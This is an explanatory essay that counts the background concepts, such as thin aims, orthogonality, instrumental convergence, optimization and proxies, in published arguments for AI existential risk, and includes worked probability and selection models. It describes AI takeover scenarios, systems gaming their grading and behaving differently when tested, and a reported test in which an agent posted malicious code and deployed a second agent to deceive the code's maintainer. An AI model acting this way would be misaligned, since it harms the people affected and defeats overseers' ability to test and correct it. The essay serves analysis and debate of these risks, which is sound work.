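# The background concepts that arguments for AI risk depend on

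## What it means for an argument to depend on a concept

An AI risk argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. Two well-known book-length versions are *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Such arguments use ideas from decision theory, evolutionary biology and machine learning, and few people know them all. Some proponents suspect that this is why so many others find the conclusion absurd, but some critics know the ideas well and still reject it. Evidence could settle how much of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with these ideas, but only once it is clear what it means for an argument to depend on an idea.

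In ordinary words, a short version of the argument goes like this:

> Companies are trying to build AI systems that outdo people at nearly every kind of mental work, including planning. The aims of such a system come from training rather than being written by hand, and they may differ from what the developers wanted. Whatever its aims are, the system will usually achieve them better if it keeps running and has more money, computers and influence. If it is much more capable than the people trying to stop it, they will probably fail. Humanity could then permanently lose control of its future, or die out.

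### Premises, concepts and facts

A premise is a claim made in an argument, and a listener can deny it. The second sentence above contains the premise that the aims produced by training may differ from what the developers wanted. A critic might answer that training instils aims quite accurately, or that the errors will be small and easy to fix.

A background concept is an idea that a listener must already have in order to understand or assess a premise. An important one for this premise is the proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. The two can diverge. If a school wants educated pupils and pays its teachers by test scores, the scores are a proxy, and teachers who drill last year's papers will raise them without educating anyone much. A listener can lack the concept of a proxy or doubt that it applies to the case, but it makes no sense to deny the concept itself.

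An argument can also depend on background facts, such as that developers train a neural network by letting a program adjust an enormous number of numerical settings until the outputs score well on some measure. Like a premise, this claim is true or false, but the speaker assumes it without arguing for it. A listener who lacks a fact like this can usually pick it up in a sentence or two, but concepts often take longer. An engineer may know every detail of training and never have thought about how something can score well on a measure without serving the measure's purpose. A headteacher may be familiar with that problem but know nothing about neural networks. The second sentence may puzzle both of them, but they need different help.

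Missing a concept is easy to confuse with denying a premise. The short argument uses "aim" in a thin sense, in which a system has an aim if it reliably steers towards some outcome and finds ways round obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. Two listeners might both object that AI doesn't want anything. The first takes "aim" to mean conscious desire, and so is missing the thin concept. The second has the concept but thinks that trained systems will lack stable aims even in this sense. That denies a premise, so explaining the word won't answer the objection.

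### Believing, following and judging

Saying that an argument depends on a concept can mean that people need the concept to believe the conclusion, to follow the reasoning, or to judge whether the reasoning is sound.

Suppose a woman hears on the radio that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks AI might wipe out humanity, and she takes his word for it. If someone asks her why an AI that runs a warehouse would resist being switched off by its owners, she says that it would be angry with them or afraid to die. In the short argument, the AI would resist because it can't move boxes while it is switched off. So she believes the conclusion without following the reasoning, and she can't judge whether the reasoning is sound. This isn't foolish, since most people believe that smoking causes cancer in much the same way, by trusting experts.

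Now suppose someone explains the point about the boxes to her. She can repeat it and apply it to other machines, so she follows that step. To judge it, she also has to see where it might fail. For example, it might not hold for a system whose only aim is to finish one small job by noon and then stop, or for one whose aims don't last from one task to the next. To come up with such cases, she needs some idea of the range of aims a system could have, which the short argument doesn't provide.

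This matters for the claim that people reject the AI risk argument because they lack a concept such as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. The radio listener believes the conclusion without having the concept, so lacking it can at most prevent someone from reaching that belief through the reasoning. Even a person who has followed every step may sensibly withhold belief if they lack the means to judge the steps. For example, a layman is right to be wary when a clever stranger proves something astonishing, even if he can't find a mistake.

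The concepts an argument depends on also vary with its wording. "We are building something more capable than ourselves and don't know how to control it" uses fewer ideas than the five sentences above. Finding out how many the published versions use requires counting them.

### Why the dependence goes unspoken

Part of the reason is how people write arguments. A careful author numbers the premises, but the concepts appear only in the wording of those premises, so they don't get numbered lines of their own.

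Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) is the best-known account of the problem among people who worry about AI risk. Contributors to the forum LessWrong define inferential distance as the number of steps or concepts a person needs to share before they can get their point across. Yudkowsky claims that speakers and listeners both expect this number to be very small. When an explanation fails, the explainer has usually gone back one step where two or more were necessary. The listener then hears someone rely, with unexplained confidence, on a statement that has no visible support, and doesn't recognize this as a gap in their own knowledge.

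In Yudkowsky's example, a biologist defends evolution on the ground that it is the simplest explanation. That reason carries weight with a physicist, who has absorbed the history of physics from Newton to Einstein. A listener without that history finds the remark mildly interesting and concludes that the biologist is too much in love with the theory. The biologist, who felt the reason was decisive, concludes that the listener is an idiot. The third sentence of the short argument, that almost any aim goes better if the system keeps running, could lead to the same exchange. It may seem close to decisive to a person trained in decision theory and like a debating trick to others.

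Yudkowsky offers an evolutionary explanation for why people misjudge the distance so badly. In his account, our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, so everyone shared the same background knowledge. A person who found a new oasis had to tell others where it was, but never had to explain what an oasis was or why water was worth drinking. Someone who asserted a thing with no obvious support was therefore lying or stupid, and our minds, shaped in those conditions, still react that way. This is conjecture, which Yudkowsky introduces with "I think", combines with known biases in how people model other minds, and doesn't test. A test would be hard to devise because nobody recorded what hunter-gatherers took for granted in conversation. The observation about failed explanations doesn't depend on this evolutionary account.

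Tact is another reason the dependence goes unstated. Even a speaker who notices the gap may avoid mentioning it because, as Yudkowsky warns, the audience will find the remark condescending.

Listeners may also fail to notice that they are missing anything, particularly when the words are familiar. Someone who hears "eigenvalue" for the first time at least knows that there is something to look up. In studies described in the University of Chicago's *All research*, native speakers of Italian and of Mandarin listened to recordings of foreign speech. The Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of what the speaker meant more when they heard Spanish, which is close to Italian, than when they heard Northern Jiangsu Chinese. The reverse was true of the Mandarin speakers. Greater confidence accounted for part of the difference. The studies did not test arguments, so they apply to AI risk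 only by analogy, but "aim" and "intelligent" are the sort of words that would produce the same effect.

### Experiments on the curse of knowledge

Speakers can be subject to what psychologists call the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how many others know it or how easily others will grasp it.

The most famous demonstration comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral work at Stanford. Newton asked "tappers" to choose from a list of twenty-five well-known songs and knock out the rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name the tune. Listeners named three of 120 songs, or 2.5 percent, according to the popular retelling in The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*. In the version popularized by Chip and Dan Heath's book *Made to Stick*, the tappers had predicted that listeners would name about 50 percent. Tappers hear the melody in their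 heads and can't easily imagine the knocking without it.

Newton's experiment showed that speakers can greatly overestimate how well they are understood. It is a poor model of a missing concept, though, because the songs were well known. The listeners presumably had the background but lacked a usable signal, so the experiment did not show that gaps in background prevent understanding.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, came closer to the case of an expert who must guess what a novice would think. They gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's earnings for 1980. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual 1980 figure filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. The right approach is to ignore the extra figure. Write X for the earnings, I₀ for what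 the first group knew and I₁ for what the second group knew. The model of the bias is then

E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀).

The left side is the informed person's guess about the uninformed forecast. If w is 0, there is no curse, and if w is 1, the informed person acts as if everyone had the answer. If the uninformed students predicted $3.00 on average and the true figure was $4.00, an informed guess of $3.40 would mean that w is 0.4.

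Diamond Shamrock, one of the companies, illustrates how the bias might arise. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned in passing that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. To a reader who has already seen the $3.66 figure, that remark stands out and seems to give the answer away, but other readers have no particular reason to notice it.

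Students showed the bias even when they were paid for accuracy. Feedback didn't help either, as the 13 students who learned the right answer after every guess did no better than the 19 who never did. Students who had not seen the 1980 figures guessed the first group's predictions without any consistent bias, which suggests that knowing the figures caused it. When two groups of nine students traded certificates that paid out the first group's average prediction, the bias in their judgments was about half as large, apparently in part because the less biased traders were somewhat more active. That estimate is rough, because the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. A person explaining AI risk to a friend has no such market to correct the bias. Camerer and colleagues concluded that the curse of knowledge makes expertise seem more widely shared than it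 is, which hides the need to pass it on.

More recent work suggests why trying harder doesn't stop people from overestimating what others know. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, had 131 students answer 40 trivia questions, see the correct answers, and estimate what share of people would know each one without studying it. Over three rounds, the students' own scores rose from 43 to 88 percent, but their average overestimate of novices' knowledge rose from 9 to 12 percentage points, and they became slightly worse at telling which questions novices would find hard. They relied less on their own experience as they learned, and when the experimenters reduced this reliance further, accuracy did not improve. This counts against the explanation that people who know the answer rely too heavily on their own experience. Tullis and Feder conclude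 that the students had lost useful information, because struggling with a question gives some indication of how hard it is, and they no longer struggled. If this is right, an explainer does better to ask listeners what they know than to try to imagine it.

The direction of the curse of knowledge holds up well, but its size depends a good deal on the task. The three extra points in the trivia study are a small effect, and some other estimates have shrunk. In one line of experiments, adults predict where a character will look for an object that somebody has moved behind the character's back, and those who know its real location tend to answer closer to it. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven large versions and estimated that the true effect is less than half the size first reported. A later replication, *Does social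 distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* (2018), found an effect of 0.33 or 0.46 standard deviations, depending on the analysis, compared with 0.47 in the original.

All these experiments concern specific information, such as a tune, an earnings figure or the location of an object. None measured whether people misjudge who has a concept. It seems likely that they do, and perhaps more severely, though this is still a guess. Someone who learned a fact last week may remember not knowing it, while someone who has thought in terms of proxies for twenty years may not remember ever thinking differently.

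### When the diagnosis is fair

Anyone can tell a critic "You lack the background", as an astrologer could tell an astronomer. If every rejection of the AI risk argument counts as a sign of missing concepts, no rejection can count against the argument.

There is also a psychological reason to distrust the reply. The psychologist Lee Ross studied what he called naive realism, people's tendency to think they see the world as it is, without bias. They then have to explain why everybody else keeps making mistakes, as Ross joked in a talk quoted in Nautilus's *Are You a Naive Realist?* Ross and Andrew Ward found that people enter political arguments confident that open-minded discussion will soon narrow the disagreement, but that this confidence usually fades, according to the introduction to You Are Not So Smart's *Transcript* of an interview with Ross. In their account, people explain opponents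 who won't change their minds as uninformed, irrational or biased, and "uninformed" is the easiest explanation to choose because it is the kindest.

The idea of inferential distance has a weakness here. Yudkowsky and LessWrong both illustrate it with evolution, where the speaker is right and sound reasoning leads from the evidence to the conclusion. With AI risk, whether such reasoning exists is disputed. The critics are also not all beginners. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was familiar with instrumental convergence. He argued about it publicly with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2019 and rejected the conclusion that Russell drew from it.

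Before concluding that a critic rejects an argument because they lack a concept, a person should name the concept and the premise it bears on, and show that plainer wording can't convey the premise without it. They also need evidence that the critic lacks the concept, beyond the disagreement itself. They could ask the critic to restate the step in terms its defenders would accept, or to apply it to a new case, such as whether an AI whose only aim was to shut itself down would resist being unplugged. A critic who says it wouldn't, because unplugging it would achieve its aim, has understood the step about staying in operation. If that critic still rejects the argument, it is for some other reason.

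A critic may lack a concept but reject the argument for another reason. To find out, one would have to teach the critic the concept and compare any change in their assessment with the change in someone who spent as long in friendly conversation with a believer and learned nothing new. The critic could become more or less convinced, since understanding a step better can also reveal what is wrong with it. Believers should also be tested on whether they understand the concept, since some, like the woman who heard Hinton on the radio, would fail. If believers fail as often as critics do, the missing concept doesn't explain why the two groups disagree.

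## Counting the concepts in published arguments for AI risk

Testing whether critics lack a concept requires a list of the concepts, which authors rarely supply. One way to make the list is to restate each premise in everyday words and check whether a listener still has a reason to accept it and to go from it to the next step. If not, the original contained an idea that the plain words leave out, and that idea counts as a concept. Often the restatement fails because the plain words suggest something the author didn't mean.

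The plain version has to reword the original without adding an explanation, because a good teacher with enough time can explain any idea in everyday words. If the plain version works only with an extra sentence of explanation, that sentence contains the concept.

A concept counts once per argument, however many premises use it, and background facts don't count. A concept counts even if the author explains it, because the listener still has to learn it. It also counts if most people already know it. For example, anyone who has seen a school teach to the test has some grasp of what a proxy is. The total is therefore the largest number of concepts a listener could be missing, and most listeners will be missing fewer.

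### One premise, phrase by phrase

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worded them so that each assumes the ones before it. In shortened form:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build "APS" systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans and are strategically aware.
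2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
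6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

The third premise contains the most concepts. It begins with "APS systems", which must meet three conditions. Advanced capability means outdoing the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Strategic awareness means, roughly, that the system could say about as well as a person what would happen if people tried to switch it off, and uses such knowledge in its plans. These two conditions can be put in plain words, but the third, that the system makes plans, can't, because "it makes plans to get what it wants" invites the reply that software doesn't want anything. Carlsmith means only that people can predict the system's behaviour by treating it as something that uses a model of the world to pick actions leading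 to outcomes it rates highly. The Go program AlphaGo meets this condition and a thermostat doesn't. This thin concept of an aim therefore counts as a background concept.

Next, these systems "seek to gain and maintain power". This sounds like greed or ambition, and a listener may well ask why a program would have either. Carlsmith explains it by instrumental convergence, which also counts as a background concept. He concedes that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term. He answers the objection that most people aren't power-hungry by pointing out that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

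The systems do this in unintended ways "because of problems with their objectives". Plain words are enough to explain the difference between having the wrong objectives and performing badly, because people already know it from work. An employee who gives a bad presentation has failed at the job, while one who steals from the company has a different goal.

Carlsmith argues that it is "much harder" to build systems with the right objectives because developers search among possible systems for ones that do well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding what those systems aim at. A listener who isn't given this reason will think of ordinary programming errors and expect programmers to fix them. Understanding the reason requires the concepts of optimization, which is the search for whatever scores high, and of a proxy. They count separately because a person can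 have one without the other. Many parents know that exam results are a poor measure of education, but have never thought about a search that would find and exploit its flaws without anyone intending it.

Nothing else in the premise counts as a background concept. "On any of the inputs they'd encounter if deployed" means in any situation the system encounters once it is in use. The idea is familiar from hiring, where someone who interviews well may still do the job badly. "Superficially attractive to deploy" means it looks good enough to release.

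So the third premise uses four concepts. The sixth adds orthogonality, the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The other four premises add none, which brings Carlsmith's total to five. The sixth premise needs orthogonality because a listener might think that a very intelligent system would work out what is good and run the world well, in which case losing power to it would be no catastrophe. Carlsmith replies that a program built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it gets cleverer.

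### Eight versions of the argument

*Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), which Yudkowsky wrote for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most technical of the eight. Its first thesis is that a sufficiently smart AI could improve its own thinking, reinvest the gains, and reach very high levels of intelligence before it ran out of quick improvements. The second and third are orthogonality and instrumental convergence. The fourth is that human values are complex, so a superintelligence with randomly chosen goals would do nothing people consider worthwhile. The fifth is that human values are also fragile, so getting them 90 percent right doesn't secure 90 percent of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits in Yudkowsky's phone number doesn't reach someone 90 percent similar to him. The first lemma is that programmers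 should have an AI work out what people would want on reflection, rather than give it a hand-written list of nice-sounding goals. The second is that building a friendly AI will take a good deal of extra work.

Yudkowsky states as theses several ideas that other authors leave unstated, but the wording of these theses relies on further concepts. Yudkowsky explains orthogonality with an agent that always chooses the option with the greatest expected number of paperclips, which requires the concept of expected utility. The complexity thesis uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. It also concerns idealized preferences, which are what people would want after reflecting thoroughly on their own thinking.

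Nate Soares gave a plainer version in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015). He claimed that humans have a general ability to solve problems and achieve goals, that AI systems could have much more of it, that the decisions of such systems will shape the future, and that the results won't be good by default. He considered the third claim the least certain. The argument depends on a concept of intelligence as a general ability to get results rather than book learning, because otherwise it is hard to see why the most intelligent party should end up in control. The second claim depends on two more concepts. One is that brains are physical systems, so a computer could in principle do whatever they do. The other is that the history of natural selection is evidence of how hard general intelligence is to produce. The genus *Homo* split off only 2.8 million years ago, a very short time for evolution,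 so whatever makes humans so much more capable than other animals can't be extremely complicated.

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart collected ten lines of reasoning in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, published in 2024. Three of them differ enough to be worth counting:

- **Competent non-aligned agents.** People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, won't find out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the systems so competent that they gain the power to achieve them.
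- **Second species.** Humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better. A "species" with better abilities would dominate humans in the same way, and AI will in effect be one.
- **Expert opinion.** AI researchers, forecasters and some others are best placed to judge the risk, and the median members of these groups often give human extinction or similar disempowerment a substantial probability. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a blog version with polls attached, puts it at 0.4 to 5 percent.

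Two of the other seven concern a gradual loss of control, because people leave most decisions to AI systems that make better decisions than they do, or because events move too fast for people to make choices. A third is that AI could give some people enough power to create a future that everyone else would find catastrophic. The remaining four are that AI will speed up and spread other dangerous technologies, that developers don't understand the mechanisms inside the systems they train, that more intense competition can produce results nobody wants, and that very large changes generally carry large risks.

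The count for the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares uses *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter introduction that the two wrote with four others, separately from the book, so the book's own total may differ. *The Problem* makes one point about the remedy and four about the danger: AI won't stop at the human level, superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and building such a system would be lethally dangerous. Simply stating that the goals will be wrong gives a listener no reason to believe it. *The Problem* ties the danger to the field's current methods. As with Carlsmith's third premise, a listener needs the concepts of optimization and proxies to see why those methods would produce the wrong goals.

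The most recent version comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke as a private citizen in a podcast interview about the risk. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, Christiano puts the chance at "something like a coin flip".

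From reports of the lectures and the podcast, the case has about six premises:

1. AI is automating more and more of AI research, which could soon produce systems much better than people at almost everything, as Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.
2. Training rewards systems for high scores and not for helping people, and they are learning to game the grading, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*.
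3. Tests may not reveal the problem, because systems can recognize a test and adjust their behaviour, a point that Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports from the third lecture.
4. A system working against human control could recruit allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other.
5. Companies and governments may be unable to slow down in time, because competitors press on and weak security lets rivals steal the technology.
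6. A takeover would end human self-determination and probably kill many people.

Most of this is already in everyday words. Pupils behave better when an inspector is in the room, and most people have heard "if I don't do it, someone else will". But the second premise requires the concepts of optimization and proxies, and a listener also needs instrumental convergence to understand why a system that games its scores would go on to seize power. Geoffrey Hinton introduced the idea of orthogonality at the same event, remarking that being intelligent and wanting what people want are very different things.

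In the table, the split total counts a concept separately if a person could have it without having the others. The merged total counts concepts as one if a teacher would naturally explain them together.

| Argument | Stated premises | Concepts behind them | Split total | Merged total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2013 | Five: self-improvement goes very far; orthogonality; instrumental convergence; values are complex; values are fragile | Stated as theses: self-improvement loop, orthogonality, instrumental convergence, complexity of value, fragility of value. Unstated: thin aim, intelligence as power, optimization, expected utility, Kolmogorov complexity, idealized preferences | 11 | 5 |
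| MIRI, 2015 | Four: general intelligence exists; AI could have much more of it; such AI will shape the future; it won't be beneficial by default | Thin aim, orthogonality, instrumental convergence, optimization, intelligence as power, brains as computers, natural selection as a guide to difficulty | 7 | 4 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Six: APS systems are feasible; incentives; safe ones are harder to build; costly power-seeking; disempowerment; catastrophe | Thin aim, orthogonality, instrumental convergence, optimization, proxy | 5 | 3 |
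| AI Impacts, competent non-aligned agents | Three: AI will pursue goals; the goals won't suit humans; competence will bring power | Thin aim, orthogonality, instrumental convergence | 3 | 2 |
| AI Impacts, second species | Three: ability explains human dominance; a more able species would dominate; AI is one | Thin aim, intelligence as power | 2 | 2 |
| AI Impacts, expert opinion | Two: certain groups judge best; they see a substantial risk | None | 0 | 0 |
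| Bensinger and colleagues, 2025 | Four: no ceiling at human level; AI will pursue goals; the goals will be wrong; that would be lethal | Thin aim, orthogonality, instrumental convergence, optimization, proxy | 5 | 3 |
| Christiano, 2026 | Six: automated research; gaming of scores; unreliable tests; division of humans; failure to slow down; loss of self-determination | Thin aim, orthogonality, instrumental convergence, optimization, proxy, self-improvement loop | 6 | 4 |

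### Why the result is a range

The five longer cases, excluding the three from AI Impacts, contain five to eleven concepts when split and three to five when merged. These totals involve judgement, and another person applying the same rule would probably get totals that differ by one or two in most rows.

The merged totals come from sorting the concepts into five groups. The first covers what it means for a machine to have aims (thin aims and orthogonality). The second covers choosing by score (optimization, expected utility and proxies). The third covers how capable machines could become (intelligence as power, the self-improvement loop, brains as computers and the evidence from natural selection). The fourth contains Yudkowsky's four ideas about human values, and the fifth contains only instrumental convergence. Someone planning a lecture can use these groups, but someone trying to find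 out what a critic is missing should keep the concepts separate, because a critic may understand that machines can have aims and still assume that clever ones will have good aims.

The concepts could be split further. Carlsmith lists ten things that agentic planning does not require, including simple objectives, constant objectives and the ability to modify oneself, and a strict counter could treat each as a separate concept. The number of premises isn't fixed either. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's six premises onto a slightly different set of claims. One of these, which Carlsmith's premises don't state, is that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

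Apart from splitting, the counts also vary because an argument that gives fewer reasons uses fewer concepts. AI Impacts' premise that people won't manage to give AI systems goals that suit human welfare is in plain English, but it doesn't explain why they won't, so a listener can understand it but has no way to judge it. The argument from expert opinion needs no concepts at all. The listener only has to trust the experts, as the woman with the radio did when she took Hinton's word. Judging the argument means judging the experts, and AI Impacts notes that none of these groups of experts has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

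Facts can also replace concepts over time. In 2015 it was far from obvious that machines could outdo people at most mental work, so Soares argued for it from physics and natural selection. Christiano could instead point to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, as *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports.

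The thin concept of an aim appears in seven of the eight arguments, all but the one from expert opinion. It is easy to overlook in the argument from a second species, where the word "species" implies it because a species has interests of its own. Without those interests, better abilities wouldn't lead to domination, just as a better calculator doesn't. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence each appear in six arguments, and optimization in five. If the arguments share a core, it is these four concepts. Expected utility and the ideas about the complexity of human values appear only in Yudkowsky's 2013 version, and the arguments from computation and natural selection only in Soares's. These counts don't show whether the core concepts are indispensable or only the usual way of making the point.

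### From programmed goals to trained ones

Older versions of the argument assume that somebody writes the AI's goal. Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that an AI given the final goal to "make people happy" would turn people's pleasure centres up to maximum. Soares wrote in 2015 that computers "do exactly what you programmed them to do", and that an AI told to cure cancer might kidnap people for experiments because that was the shortest path. In both cases the system follows its instructions literally, and the difficulty is writing better ones.

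In the later versions, nobody writes the AI's goal. Carlsmith describes developers who search for systems that behave well on some measure and get systems with objectives the developers didn't choose. He also aims to avoid relying on "utility function maximization". Christiano starts with systems that learn to get high scores. Optimization plays a different role in the older and newer arguments. For Soares, the AI optimizes by comparing predicted outcomes and acting to bring about the ones it ranks highest. For Carlsmith and Christiano, an important part of the danger comes earlier, from the optimization that produces the AI. A system can understand what people want and still have learned to pursue something else. A listener who knows only the older concern may object that current models understand perfectly well what people mean by "cure cancer", which may answer the worry about literal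 instructions but not the worry about training.

Recent versions can also use observed behaviour in place of some explanation. Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task. According to Field, when the human who maintained the code got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. The example illustrates how deceiving people can serve an unrelated goal. It doesn't establish how often systems would do this or whether they would go on to seek power on a large scale, so it replaces only part of the concept.

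These eight arguments do shift away from decision theory, but they are a small, hand-picked set, and several come from the same few people. The MIRI texts come closest to a comparison that holds the authors constant. Expected utility is absent from the key points of the 2025 text, unlike those of 2013 and 2015, but the 2025 text is an introduction, which would favour plainer language in any year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016. Carlsmith also regards the basic idea as fairly constant: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad they might have reason to disempower people. On this view, the main change is in which part of an old argument gets the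 most explanation.

### Concepts and uncertain premises

A long argument can seem unlikely because so many things have to be true at once. Carlsmith's estimate works this way. Each premise gets a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, and multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true:

P(1 to 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The vertical bar means "given that". Carlsmith's original numbers, from April 2021, were as follows.

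| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Much harder to build safe ones | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. It disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

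Carlsmith gave the third and fifth premises the lowest probabilities. He thought it possible that strong selection against visible power-seeking during training would do much to make systems safe. The fourth premise's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of what the fifth premise requires.

Carlsmith described the result as unstable. It ranged from about 1 to 40 percent using optimistic and pessimistic numbers for each premise, and the central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10 percent. A person who now treats the first two premises as certain, and changes nothing else, gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10 percent.

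Concepts don't belong in this product. Each additional concept makes an argument harder to follow, but only premises add ways for the conclusion to be false. If 60 percent of an audience has each of Carlsmith's five concepts, and having one makes a person no more likely to have another, then 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent of the audience, has all five. The chance of catastrophe doesn't depend on how many people that is.

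Listeners who can't follow an argument have reason to be less confident in their assessment of it, but their estimate could be too high as easily as too low. A concept can affect the probability, though, if it fits the world badly. Carlsmith says muddled abstractions about agentic planning are one of the most likely ways for the argument to mislead. If trained systems don't plan in the required sense, a premise is false, so doubt about whether they do should lower the probability of that premise. The effort of learning the concept isn't a reason to lower the probability further.

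Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make the final estimate too low. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises lowers the result even when nothing about the world has changed. If a cautious person never goes above 90 percent, six premises give at most 53 percent, twelve give 28 percent and twenty give 12 percent. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises are true. If power-seeking AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, much would have gone wrong that made the next step more likely, and someone who pictures today's world instead will set that step's probability too low. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky's discussion of a "Multiple Stage Fallacy" in connection with these biases. As a partial check, Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again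 got about 5 percent. Carlsmith admits that this is weak reassurance, because the same person chose both sets of numbers and was already used to the longer version when choosing the second.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities also gives the probability of only one possible route to catastrophe. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of the second premise, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Several arguments in the AI Impacts list, such as the one about AI helping people develop other dangerous technologies, don't involve power-seeking AI.

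The extra routes add less to the total risk the more they overlap. Suppose there are three, each with a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If they never happen together, the total is 15 percent. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. If they are three descriptions of the same events, it is still 5 percent. AI Impacts cautions that its ten arguments are often not independent, and that some use different concepts to describe the same path to the same catastrophe. Having fewer premises does not remove the difficulty either. Some outcomes require many things to happen, and Carlsmith points out that combining them into one or two premises can hide how many there are.

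## Optimization and expected utility

Five of the eight arguments counted above rely on optimization, and only one relies on expected utility. But for years, many people who worried about AI risk treated expected utility as the correct theory of how any capable optimizer would behave. Some of the most detailed objections to the argument are objections to that theory.

Optimization is the use of some procedure to search a set of options for ones that score highly on a numerical measure. Sorting flights by price and booking the cheapest is a simple example. When there are too many options to list, the search can proceed by small changes. In neural network training, for instance, a program repeatedly adjusts the network's settings to raise the score slightly. Because the search selects on score alone, it does not protect anything the measure leaves out. A route planner that scores routes only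 on time will send a lorry on a detour that burns ten extra litres of fuel to save one second.

The short argument at the start uses optimization at two steps. The first is the training that produces the system, and the second is the system's own search among plans, which is how it would come to prefer plans in which it keeps running. A chess program involves both kinds of search, since training fixes its settings and the program compares possible moves during a game.

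### Choosing the best of 1,000

A simple model shows how searching for the highest score affects what people want when the score is only a proxy for it. Suppose a company hires whichever of 1,000 applicants scores highest on a test. Each applicant has a true value V, which the company can't see, and a test score U = V + X, where X is error. V and X each follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are also independent, so neither gives any information about the other.

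The sum of two such quantities has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Since value and error vary equally, each contributes half of a high score on average. The new employee's true value therefore averages about 2.3.

The score is twice the employee's actual quality, but the test was still worth running. A random choice would have had an average quality of 0, and even a perfect test would have found someone at only 3.24. Testing more applicants improves the result further.

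| Applicants | Winner's test score | Winner's true value | Winner's true value if the test were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

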